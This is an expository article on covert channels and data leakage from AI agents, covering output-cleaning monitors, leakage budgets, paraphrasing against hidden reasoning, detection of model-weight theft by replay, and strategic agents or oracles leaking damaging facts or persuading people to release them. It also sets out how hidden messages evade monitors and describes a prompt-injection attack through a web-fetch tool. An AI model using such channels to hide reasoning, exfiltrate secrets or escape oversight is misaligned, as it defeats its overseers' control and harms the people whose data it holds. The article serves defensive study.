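All outgoing text goes through a single exit, where a series of steps can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel it. The first step removes invisible characters, replaces foreign letters that look like ordinary ones, and puts the fields of structured data in a fixed order, none of which a reader notices. Later steps block credentials, estimate how much hidden data a message could hold, and standardise its spacing and punctuation. Another step applies one standard form wherever the sender could choose between synonyms, between a contraction and its full form, or between active and passive voice. An operator can instead have a language model rephrase the whole message,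 which leaves the sender fewer choices that could carry hidden data.

The monitor can also control when messages leave. In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it, because the gaps between them no longer depended on when the agent tried to send. Dyer and colleagues showed in 2012 that measures with less overhead, such as random delays and variable padding, still leak. Sending at a fixed pace is optional because it makes people wait.

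Each destination also has a budget in bits, which refills at a set rate. A suspicious message uses up as many bits as it could be hiding. For example, Base64 text uses 64 symbols, so it holds at most 6 bits per character. If the budget is 600 bits and refills at 1 bit per second, a 100-character Base64 string uses all of it, and a second string of the same length has to wait ten minutes.

The estimates are deliberately high, so a legitimate attachment can also exhaust the budget. Estimating the information in an ordinary sentence is harder, because it depends on what else the agent could have written, which the sentence does not show. If one outsider can read several destinations, their budgets add up, as the rates of separate covert channels do, so an operator would also need an overall limit.

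### Coarser pictures and quieter sound

Images and sound contain far more detail than people notice, which leaves more room for hidden data than text does. The monitor rounds each pixel's colours to a coarser scale, with changes too small to see. In sound, it removes everything outside the range of human hearing and any component much quieter than the loudest one. Rounding colours more coarsely would also destroy larger variations, but at some point it would visibly degrade the picture.

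A sender can also encode data in the order of a series of images. Four images can arrive in 24 orders, so their order can carry up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The monitor sorts the images by a fingerprint calculated from each file, which replaces the order the agent chose.

Average brightness is harder to control, because giving every image the same brightness would make the images useless. The monitor instead rounds each image's average brightness to the nearest of eight levels, which caps this channel at log₂ 8, or 3 bits per image. In the tests, a sender using one bit per image got every bit through. At the full 3 bits, 43 images would be enough to send a 128-bit encryption key. Metere reports a limit on the channel and does not claim to have closed it.

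### Signatures for trusted media

Data can also be encoded as audible tones or visible patterns. A filter strong enough to remove these would ruin speech, music and pictures. Metere considers it intractable to distinguish media carrying such data from genuine media by examining the content, so the monitor checks who made the file.

When the system starts, an auditor fixes lists of trusted signing keys and permitted media types, such as synthetic speech or charts. A trusted tool signs each file it makes. Before a file leaves, the monitor checks that the signature is valid, that it belongs to this exact file, and that the media type is permitted. Files that pass all three checks leave unchanged, and the monitor coarsens everything else. Without these lists, it coarsens every file.

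This avoids damaging genuine media, but a signature proves only which tool made a file and that nobody has altered it since. Metere concedes that an attacker who takes over a signing tool could have it sign anything until the tool restarts. Even an uncompromised charting tool draws the numbers and labels the agent supplies. The agent's choices can therefore remain in a signed chart, which skips the cleaning.

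Unsigned sound in the audible range remains an arms race, in Metere's words. The filter stopped the few audible encodings tested, but a more robust one might get through. An operator who cannot accept that risk can block all unsigned sound.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Metere tested the monitor with programs that hid random bits in harmless messages and matching receivers that tried to recover them. It would seem natural to judge the defence by how many bits the receiver gets right. If that share is a, the formula for the noisy lamp gives a capacity of

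1 − H(a),

where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. This is zero only if the receiver is right exactly half the time, and a limited number of guesses rarely comes out at exactly half. One receiver in the audio tests was right 52.7 percent of the time, which the formula turns into a leak of 0.002 bits per use. But a receiver that always answers 0 would score 52.7 percent too if the secret happened to contain that many zeros, and it would have learned nothing.

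Mutual information avoids this mistake because it measures whether the receiver's answers depend on the hidden bits. If the answer never changes, it doesn't depend on those bits, so the mutual information is zero.

Small samples create another error, since random data always contain some accidental patterns. Metere subtracts a standard correction,

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2),

where r is the number of possible hidden values, c the number of possible recovered values, and N the number of observations. Any result below zero counts as zero. With two possible values on each side and 1,000 observations, the correction is about 0.0007 bits.

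This also limits how small a leak the test can find. With 1,000 flashes, it would usually report zero leakage for the lamp that is wrong 49 times in 100, even though that lamp can eventually leak a key.

### The results

For text, Metere ran 20 trials per channel in each of two settings. In the default setting, the monitor enforces only the block on credentials and the steps that don't degrade the output for an honest reader. It logs what the other steps would have done but doesn't apply them, because they could damage a table, code or an attachment. In the full enforcement setting, the monitor applies every step.

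| Output | Measure | No defence | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Average cut in capacity | – | 60.2% by default, 100% under full enforcement |
| Fine detail in images | Bits the receiver got right | 100% | 50.0 to 50.6% |
| Brightness | Most bits per image | about 8 | 3 |
| Order of four images | Most bits per batch | about 4.6 | 0 |
| Sound above human hearing | Bits the receiver got right | 100% | 52.7% |
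| Very quiet tones | Bits the receiver got right | 99.4% | 51.1% |

The default average of 60.2 percent is a misleading measure of safety. Metere lists default results for nine text channels. The monitor closed five of them completely and left the other four fully open. (These nine average 55.6 percent, while the published mean covers eleven channels.) An attacker who knows the defence will use an open channel. The monitor flagged every attempt on the open channels, but that helps only if somebody reads the log in time.

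Full enforcement reduced the measured capacity of every text channel to zero. A separate test with 40 trials per channel examined word choice and grammar, which are among the hardest places to detect hidden data. The receivers recovered practically all of the hidden data without a defence, but did no better than guessing after the monitor standardised the wording.

Metere does not report how many legitimate messages full enforcement would damage or how long it would delay them. Without those figures, operators cannot tell whether full enforcement is usable for a particular job, and those who find it too disruptive will go back to the default setting.

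### What the zeros cover

Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the monitor, and Metere wrote the fifteen hiding programs used to test it. A defence will usually do well against attacks that its own designer chose, so the results need outside testing. Metere invites this and suggests adding programs that suit each field, since someone attacking a hospital would hide data differently from someone attacking a bank.

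Some of the zero results do not rest on trials alone, because when the monitor turns every version of a message into the same text, no receiver can tell the versions apart. This holds only for the variations the monitor covers. A pair of synonyms missing from its list passes through unchanged, and the benchmark did not include full rephrasing by a language model, which might catch such a pair.

The other measurements of zero depend on the receivers used in the test. A better receiver might learn more from the same message, so the measurements give a lower limit on how much information got through, but guaranteeing secrecy requires an upper limit.

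### Paraphrasing

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) wanted to stop models from hiding steps of their reasoning in their answers. They built programs that used language models to hide a random message in an answer, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answer, and checked whether the message survived.

Some of these methods hid many bits in an answer without making it noticeably worse, but after paraphrasing, almost none conveyed more than 2 bits per answer. The main result was an average of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. By comparison, the original answers in one set had nearly 800 bits of entropy each.

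Roger and Greenblatt calculated these figures from how often a whole message arrived without error. Their formula counts a 30-bit message that arrives intact one time in ten as about 2.5 bits. It understates the leak because it treats a message with a single wrong bit as completely lost, although two other estimation methods gave similar results.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, leaking a 128-bit key takes about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly 7,000 words. That is far too much for one email, but an agent that writes reports all day could produce it. Paraphrasing therefore works best when combined with a limit on how much text the agent can send.

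The paraphraser has to be good enough to preserve the quality of the text but too weak to read the hidden message and carry it over. GPT-3.5 managed this for GPT-4's answers to maths problems with little loss, but on general questions the quality score fell by 8 percent. As the best models improve, a paraphraser weak enough to trust may become too weak to preserve the quality of their text. The paraphraser can also become a target, because the text it receives may contain instructions addressed to it. Metere's monitor prompts its paraphraser to treat the text purely as data, which reduces this risk but cannot rule it out.

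According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), Mathew and colleagues later showed that two models trained against a paraphraser could still pass hidden messages through it.

Roger and Greenblatt also identified choices that a paraphraser has trouble removing even when it flags them as suspicious. A weaker model may be unable to replace an example in an answer with another that works as well. In program code, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be swapped without breaking anything.

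### Choosing among legitimate answers

Even a perfect paraphraser would not remove the difficulty with examples. Cleaning can merge messages that mean the same thing, but it must preserve differences in meaning for the agent to remain useful. If several answers are acceptable, the agent's choice among them therefore survives cleaning. Suppose a user asks for five good examples and there are 100 suitable ones. There are about 75 million ways to pick five, so the selection can carry up to 26 bits, however the monitor rewords the answer.

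As with Lampson's bill, masking would close this channel only if the user knew the right answer in advance.

In their design for AgenticOS, Zhao and colleagues accept that no system can completely eliminate covert channels. They list four that remain and suggest ways to narrow them:

| What the agent can vary | How AgenticOS would limit it |
|---|---|
| When it makes a request | Send requests together in fixed time windows |
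| How long its output is | Pad the output to fixed-size blocks |
| Whether it makes a request at all | Limit the number of requests |
| Which legitimate content it chooses | Require templates with a fixed set of options |

AgenticOS exists only as a design, so nobody has measured how much capacity would remain. But templates let us calculate an upper limit without testing any hiding methods. Suppose an agent may send one form an hour, at a fixed time, with four fields that each offer eight options. There are 8⁴, or 4,096, possible forms, and the agent can also send nothing, so an observer sees one of 4,097 possibilities each hour. No encoding, known or unknown, can therefore send more than just over 12 bits an hour through these forms, or about 288 bits a day.

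Each time an agent has an opportunity to send a message, it can leak one bit by either sending it or staying silent. Filler messages could hide the silences, but they are a nuisance to recipients.

Strict output forms suit an agent that approves invoices or sorts support requests, but not one that writes essays or software, because nobody can list all the acceptable essays or programs beforehand. Cleaning that agent's outputs removes an unknown share of the capacity, and only a limit on volume constrains the rest.

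### Limits for model weights

Limits on volume work best when the data worth stealing is very large. A model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, can take up several terabytes, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief would have to send data for a long time or cause an unusual rise in traffic that the company could detect and block.

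Anthropic called this control preliminary and experimental, and said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. When it announced the measures, it also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed the limits among its main controls, and said that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers.

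A company that sells access to a model cannot set the output limit below what its customers need, which may be hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controls the server could hide the model's weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for this by replay. The company logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed, a number that fixes the random choices the model makes while writing. A trusted server then regenerates a random sample of the answers with the same seeds. Unaltered answers should match except for rare differences caused by rounding in the hardware. To avoid detection, an attacker can hide data only in deviations small enough to pass for these differences.

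For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this defense leaves an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take over 200 days instead of about one. The result assumes the attacker has no side channels, such as timing, and cannot tamper with the logs or the trusted server. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another.

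A limit that protects weights does very little to protect small secrets. Half a percent of 1,000 gigabytes is 5 gigabytes. Over a day, that is about 460,000 bits per second, or about 4,600 times the threshold for a high rate in the old US criteria.

In October 2026, a follow-up by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that the replay check was also difficult to turn into a usable alarm. They tested a version that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 rule classed as dangerous, and it went off in at least 98 percent of harmless runs of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this result applies to only one way of using their rule.

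The follow-up instead proposes a running score that starts at 1, rises when an answer deviates suspiciously and falls otherwise. The researchers set the steps so that an honest server's score does not rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long monitoring lasts. They allow another 1 in 200 for the chance that they misjudged the normal rate of deviations, for a total of 1 percent. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and hardware stay like those used to set the score.

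The new alarm never went off in harmless runs. It caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. Attackers who knew the seeds sometimes escaped detection. On one model, they leaked about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit key would take only about 4,300, or about 15 answers of the length in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method can slow the theft of weights but cannot prevent that of small secrets.

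Replay also does not protect against hidden instructions, because it only detects a server whose output departs from what the model would normally write. If an agent leaks data because it followed instructions in a web page, the page's text is part of the logged prompt, so the trusted server would produce the same leak and report a match.

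## How much leakage can oversight tolerate?

How much leakage is tolerable depends on what there is to steal. A limit that makes stealing model weights very slow may do nothing to protect a password. The table compares four secrets at two leakage rates. The first, 1 bit per second, is a rate the US Defense Department once accepted in most settings. The second, 12 bits an hour, is roughly the most an agent can leak if it may send only one short multiple-choice form an hour.

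| Secret | Size | Time to leak at 1 bit per second | Time to leak at 12 bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | about 250,000 years | about 76 million years |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | about 4 minutes | about 21 hours |
| Six-digit code | about 20 bits | 20 seconds | two forms |
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | at most 1 bit | 1 second | one form |

The second rate is 300 times slower than the first, which gives the key's owner most of an extra day but hardly helps the patient.

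Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy*, distinguish two kinds of system. One fails once a small, fixed amount of information escapes, and the other fails only if a channel keeps running at a high rate. Keys, codes and diagnoses need protection from small leaks, so the small message criterion that Moskowitz and Kang proposed suits them better than a limit on channel capacity. The owner has to work out which short message would do the most harm, and an agent may be able to work that out too.

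### When the sender chooses what to leak

Suppose a personnel file has 1,000 yes-or-no entries, one of which would ruin the employee if it became known. An outsider guessing that entry is right half the time. If a fault leaks one bit by revealing an entry at random, the outsider's chance of being right rises to 50.05 percent. If an agent leaks one bit by choosing to reveal the damaging entry, the chance rises to 100 percent.

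Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem. A limit on capacity restricts how much an outsider can learn, but he argues that, contrary to what designers often assume, it doesn't restrict the harm when the sender and receiver can both reason about what matters. If both can work out which fact would be most damaging, the sender can use the whole channel to send that fact without identifying it first. An ordinary billing program wouldn't single out a customer's credit score over a random part of the record, but a strategic agent has reason to.

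The sender and receiver can coordinate without agreeing on anything beforehand by relying on Schelling points, which are options that people choose independently because the options stand out. For example, two people who lose each other in a town may both go to the main square.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage also limits harm if the designer can establish any one of three conditions:

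- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough understanding for the same harmful fact to stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary limits often meet the third condition when the harm depends on many bits, as with model weights. The condition is much harder to meet when the harm depends on a single yes or no, such as a diagnosis. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, the entropy of the diagnosis is only about 0.011 bits.

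The third condition is also too weak as he states it. If yes and no are equally likely and the channel carries half a bit, which is half the entropy of the answer, the receiver can still be right 89 percent of the time. Elsewhere in the note he sets a stricter and more convincing standard, that the channel should carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

### How far the argument reaches

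The note is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Schroeder de Witt supports it with studies in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that agents coordinate better when they have shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge. The evidence for this step is thin, because coordination games are much simpler than agreeing, without discussion, on which line of a confidential file would do the most damage.

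However, an outsider who can get a hidden instruction to the agent does not need a shared understanding, because the instruction can specify what to look for and how to encode the answer. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web-fetch tool worked this way. His site asked for the user's identity and supplied links that served as an alphabet for spelling it out, so the agent only had to follow the instructions. This makes the problem more urgent than the note suggests, but it also means that keeping instructions out reduces the harm a small leak can do.

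Malicious software could be selective long before language models existed. A programmer could write a Trojan horse to look for a particular field, and Lampson's service could have done the same. But the programmer had to choose the field in advance, without seeing the data. An agent can read a file that nobody anticipated and then decide what in it is worth sending.

Schroeder de Witt argues against expecting better AI to help the defender as much as the attacker. On this view, a more capable defender mainly gets better at monitoring, probing and reducing the channel's capacity, and agents can counter all three by disguising their messages, checking whom they are talking to, and using the remaining capacity for the most damaging fact. This is plausible for a defender who only watches the channel, but it doesn't account for one who uses the same capability to work out which facts the agent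 doesn't need and withholds them.

### What a leak is worth to an attacker

Researchers in quantitative information flow, which measures how much a program's visible behaviour reveals about its secrets, had already distinguished the size of a leak from its value. In 2009, Geoffrey Smith objected to using mutual information as the measure because it can be the same for a harmless leak and a disastrous one.

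Two programs that handle a random 128-bit key can leak the same number of bits on average but give an attacker very different chances of guessing the key. For example, a program that reveals the whole key one time in eight and nothing otherwise leaks 16 bits on average, as does a program that always reveals the same 16 bits of the key. An attacker who gets one guess succeeds at least one time in eight against the first program, but only about one time in 2¹¹² against the second.

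Min-entropy leakage captures the difference. Let V be the chance that an attacker guesses the secret in one try. The leakage is

log₂(V after observing / V before observing).

Before observing anything, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret is 2⁻¹²⁸. The program that reveals everything one time in eight raises it to about 2⁻³, so it leaks 125 bits. The other program raises it to 2⁻¹¹², so it leaks 16 bits.

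This measure assumes that the attacker must guess the exact secret at the first attempt. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, removed that assumption. A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's reward, between 0 and 1, for guessing w when the secret is x. It can reward a guess that is close, that gets part of the secret right, or that correctly names one of its properties. If π(x) is the probability of secret x, the best expected reward before observing anything is

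V_g = max over w of Σ π(x) g(w, x).

The leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio between the values after and before.

*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, 2013) illustrates this with a database that holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users. A program reveals one randomly chosen user's password and identifies the user. How serious this leak is depends on what the attacker wants.

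| Attacker's goal | Chance before | Chance after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 passwords | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ | 10 bits |
| One particular user's password | 0.098% | 0.198% | 1.016 bits |
| Any user's password | 0.098% | 100% | 10 bits |

The first and last rows have the same leakage because the measure is a ratio, even though the first attacker still has no realistic chance and the last is certain to succeed. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* therefore also measures the difference between an attacker's chances before and after the leak, which is negligible in the first row and about 0.999 in the last. It suggests, roughly, that a leak matters only when both the ratio and the difference are large. If the gain function is in money, the difference is what the attacker can expect to earn from the leak, which a defender can compare with the cost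 of the attack.

### What the note adds

The same researchers proved that if an outsider can observe one of at most N possible outputs, seeing it multiplies the attacker's expected reward by at most N, whatever the secret is and whatever the attacker wants. One bit allows two outputs, so it can at most double the reward. Doubling the chance of guessing a 256-bit key still leaves it negligible, but doubling a 50 percent chance of guessing a diagnosis makes a correct guess certain.

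The result holds for every encoding of the secret, including one that a strategic sender chooses. A limit on outputs therefore bounds harm at a multiple of the existing risk, but this bound is useless for secrets that are easy to guess.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that the field had already measured leaks by their value and studied attackers who adapt. But in this field, he says, an analyst specifies what the attacker wants, whereas strategic agents can look for whatever leak has the greatest effect. Existing mathematics could already cover that choice. His note mainly adds a warning to designers that a small capacity does not prove small harm, with an explanation of why the warning applies especially to agents.

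### Averages and hard limits

Leakage limits of the same size in bits can give very different protection, as *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper presents ADLER, a system for answering questions about private documents. A small model on the user's device and a larger model in the cloud write the answer together, one token at a time. The small model reads the document, while the larger one sees only the answer so far and what the user has approved, such as the question.

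ADLER limits how much an answer can reveal about a private document. For each token, it adds an amount to a running total based on how far the document has shifted the odds from what they would have been without it. When the total reaches a set budget, the document stops influencing the answer. The total is measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats.

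With a budget of 4 nats, or 5.8 bits, Yuan and colleagues can guarantee only that the cloud has at most a 34 percent chance of guessing such a code. To guarantee a chance below 0.1 percent, they need a budget of 0.006 nats. A choice from a fixed menu of 54 answers also carries about 5.8 bits, but it can raise the chance of guessing the code from one in a million to at most 54 in a million. With a menu of 1,000 answers, the chance is still at most 0.1 percent.

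The ledger's guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average leakage. A system could stay within 4 nats by revealing the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise, much like the program that reveals a key one time in eight. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say stricter versions of the ledger would make the answers less useful. The residual capacity Metere measured is also an average. An owner who wants to protect a short secret should therefore ask for a limit on the number of possible outputs as well as a low figure in bits.

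### Short answers and fixed menus

Safety researchers considered very short outputs for a different purpose, to stop an AI from persuading people to release it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that a highly intelligent oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions, might use its answers this way. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle wants to escape and some message would get it released.

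A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. Designers who want more general answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, but nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably.

Safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but answering a question takes 10 bits because it has 1,024 possible answers. The designers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the oracles have no incentive to cooperate. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message and benefit when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each oracle to pursue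 only the reward for its current answer. A company can't easily verify that a model it has trained meets this requirement, and agents that work towards a goal over many steps don't fit it well.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned oracle offers little guarantee of safety, because people still act on its advice.

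A menu of permitted outputs is useful for limiting leakage because software can enforce it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a fixed procedure that converts whatever a model writes into one of a set of permitted outputs and discards everything else. The number of permitted outputs therefore limits how much each message can leak, even if a hidden instruction has taken over the model.

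Menus can also help with open-ended work. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a design from researchers at Amazon, divides a task between a private agent, which holds the secrets but has no network access, and a public agent, which has network access but no secrets. The private agent gives a short brief to the public agent, which does the research and returns a list of options. The private agent then selects one. A selection from 256 options reveals at most 8 bits, however much the private agent has read. The brief may reveal more, so the design counts that leakage too. The researchers have not yet implemented this part of L3M.

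Eisenach and colleagues require that the public agent can understand the options without knowing the secrets. This keeps secrets out of the list, but an attacker who controls the public agent could still write the list. Each option could then stand for a possible answer to the attacker's question, as the links did on Paul's site. Eight bits are enough to identify one of 256 diseases. A list the owner wrote beforehand is safer, though it limits what the agent can do.

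### Secrets that expire

Replacing a secret regularly can make a slow leak harmless. Gligor applied this idea to session keys in 1993, and it also works for an agent that can leak up to 12 bits an hour. If the system replaces a 256-bit key every eight hours, at most 96 bits of each key can leak while it is in use. An attacker would still have to guess the other 160 bits, which is infeasible.

The agent also has to lose access to the old keys. Otherwise it could keep leaking an expired key, and an eavesdropper who had recorded messages encrypted with that key could read them later. Passwords, access tokens and temporary links can expire in this way, but owners can't schedule when a diagnosis, a criminal record or a merger plan stops being sensitive.

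### Facts the agent never sees

An agent cannot leak a secret that never affects what it does. Keeping the secret from influencing the agent is the simplest protection when the secret is short and does not expire, and Schroeder de Witt's argument does not apply because the sender has nothing to choose from. However, the agent may need the secret for its work.

Sometimes an agent needs only a result, not the private information behind it. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that share private information with each other, and gives the example of arranging a meeting. One agent has a list of the hours when a person is unavailable and the reasons why. The agent that coordinates the meeting needs only a suitable time. Removing words such as "medical" from the full list may not help, because the pattern of hours can reveal the reason. In MNC, the application lists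 the possible messages, from the full explanation to a single time slot, and the system picks the least risky one that is sufficient for the task. If none is safe enough, a trusted broker can do the calculation and return only the result. Otherwise the system declines or asks the user.

Xu and colleagues limit both the risk of each message and the total risk. The risk scores come from rules or a trained estimator, so the limits are only as good as those scores. The broker also needs access to the secret. Using a broker is an improvement if it is a small program that someone can check, but much less of one if it is another language model.

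Yuan and colleagues measured what is lost by withholding facts from a cloud model. In 300 mathematical word problems, they treated the numbers as private and gave the model only placeholders. In the alternative that leaks nothing about the numbers, the cloud model writes a program for the problem, and the user's device runs it offline on the real numbers.

| Method, with the smaller local model | Correct answers | Average charge |
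|---|---|---|
| Cloud model without the numbers | 2.4% | none |
| Small model alone | 41.0% | none |
| Program written in the cloud and run on the device | 69.1% | none |
| ADLER with a budget of 16 nats | 2.4% | 16 nats |
| ADLER with no limit | 83.4% | 72 nats |
| Cloud model with the full problem | 91.8% | not measured |

A budget of 16 nats would be large enough to release a six-digit code, but it was too small to improve on the cloud model when that model was not given the numbers. Without a limit, ADLER beat the program by 14 percentage points and was counted as leaking the equivalent of about 104 bits on average. Yuan and colleagues recommend the program to users who cannot accept that leakage. It suits arithmetic, where the structure of the problem is separate from the private values. They had no equivalent for questions about the contents of a document, where the model has to understand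 the private text itself.

### Per second, per task or per secret

A leakage budget must apply to a period or an object, and the choice can matter more than the budget's size. The next table shows how much could leak in a year under three budgets if an agent performs 100 tasks a day.

| Budget | Most that could leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 31.5 million bits, or about 4 megabytes |
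| 10 bits per task | 365,000 bits, or about 46 kilobytes |
| 10 bits per secret | 10 bits about that secret |

A leakage budget per second is the easiest to enforce because it doesn't require knowing what the agent has read. But it suits only large collections such as model weights, and the total it allows grows for as long as the agent runs.

With a budget per task, the owner can allow more leakage for a long report than for a calendar entry. But an attacker may be able to start many tasks, or divide a secret among them. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so a limit of ten bits per task would still let an attacker leak the whole code in two tasks.

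A budget per secret comes closest to limiting harm. Yuan and colleagues show that the leakage limits for separate answers add up, so a user who asks n questions about a document, each with a budget of β, could extract up to nβ. They conclude that leakage should be tracked per document, not per conversation. The running total would also have to cover every agent that can read the document, since two agents tracked separately could each leak half.

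Eisenach and colleagues propose keeping a similar account for each kind of information, such as payroll data. Their system would count how much of it an agent has read and how much the agent has sent out since. The agent cannot have leaked more than the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that reads 64 bytes and then sends two messages of 50 bytes has leaked at most 64 bytes. The system counts data when the agent reads it because, as with labels, nobody can trace a model's output back to particular inputs. This bound works well for an agent that reads little and writes a lot, but it does not help protect information as short as a diagnosis, which fits in a single byte.

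Such accounts require someone to label the data, and the labels may miss related facts. A person's prescriptions can reveal the diagnosis even if the diagnosis never leaves the hospital. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* offers some reassurance by proving that a channel's capacity also limits what the channel reveals about related secrets. A ledger for the diagnosis would therefore have to include what the agent sends after reading the prescriptions.

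A budget per secret also runs out, and then either the agent must stop using the document in anything that leaves the system or a person must approve an increase. If the owner renews the budget every month, it again limits only the rate of leakage.

### What an audit adds

An audit can limit the total loss when a leak is slow. If stealing a terabyte of weights takes 200 days and the company notices after a week, the thief has 3.5 percent of them. Detection within a month would limit the loss to 15 percent. Zhao and colleagues had this combination of slow leaks and auditing in mind for AgenticOS, which aims to reduce covert channels to a low rate that operators can model and monitor.

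The value of an audit also depends on what the owner can do after finding a leak. A company can replace a leaked key, but a hospital can't make a leaked diagnosis secret again, although it can warn the patient and protect others. For short secrets that never expire, an audit is useful mostly for preventing further leaks.

Auditors also need a complete record. Yuan and colleagues tested an older method in which a small model on the device drafted text for the cloud model to accept or reject. They hid a six-digit code in each document. The answers never contained it, so an auditor who checked only the answers would have found no leak. But in 5 of 48 sessions in which the code was requested, all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts.

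ADLER is designed so that the answer, the approved material and the cloud's replies determine every message the device sends. From these three inputs, its designers reconstructed all 57,372 transcripts they checked. An auditor who examines the answer has therefore examined everything the document could have influenced, apart from the timing of the messages.

Schroeder de Witt expects some audits to become less effective. An inspector can pose as an accomplice to find out whether an agent will pass on secrets. If agents can authenticate each other, for example with digital signatures, the inspector can no longer do this convincingly. The same authentication protects honest agents from impostors, so forbidding it would create other risks.

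### Who sets the limit

Like the US catalogue of security controls, the newer designs for agents leave the limit to the owner or operator. Yuan and colleagues offer the most explicit method for choosing a budget, which starts from the risk that the user is willing to accept. If a secret has m equally likely values and the user will tolerate a probability r that an outsider guesses it, the largest safe budget in nats is

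β = r ln(rm) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − 1/m)).

For a six-digit code, m is a million. For a diagnosis that is equally likely to be yes or no, m is 2, and an outsider would guess right half the time without any leak. If the patient will accept outsiders guessing right 51 percent of the time, the formula gives a total budget of 0.0002 nats, or about 0.0003 bits, for as long as the diagnosis matters. Few agents that have read the diagnosis and can choose their own words could demonstrably stay within that budget, so in practice the hospital would have to keep the diagnosis from the agent.
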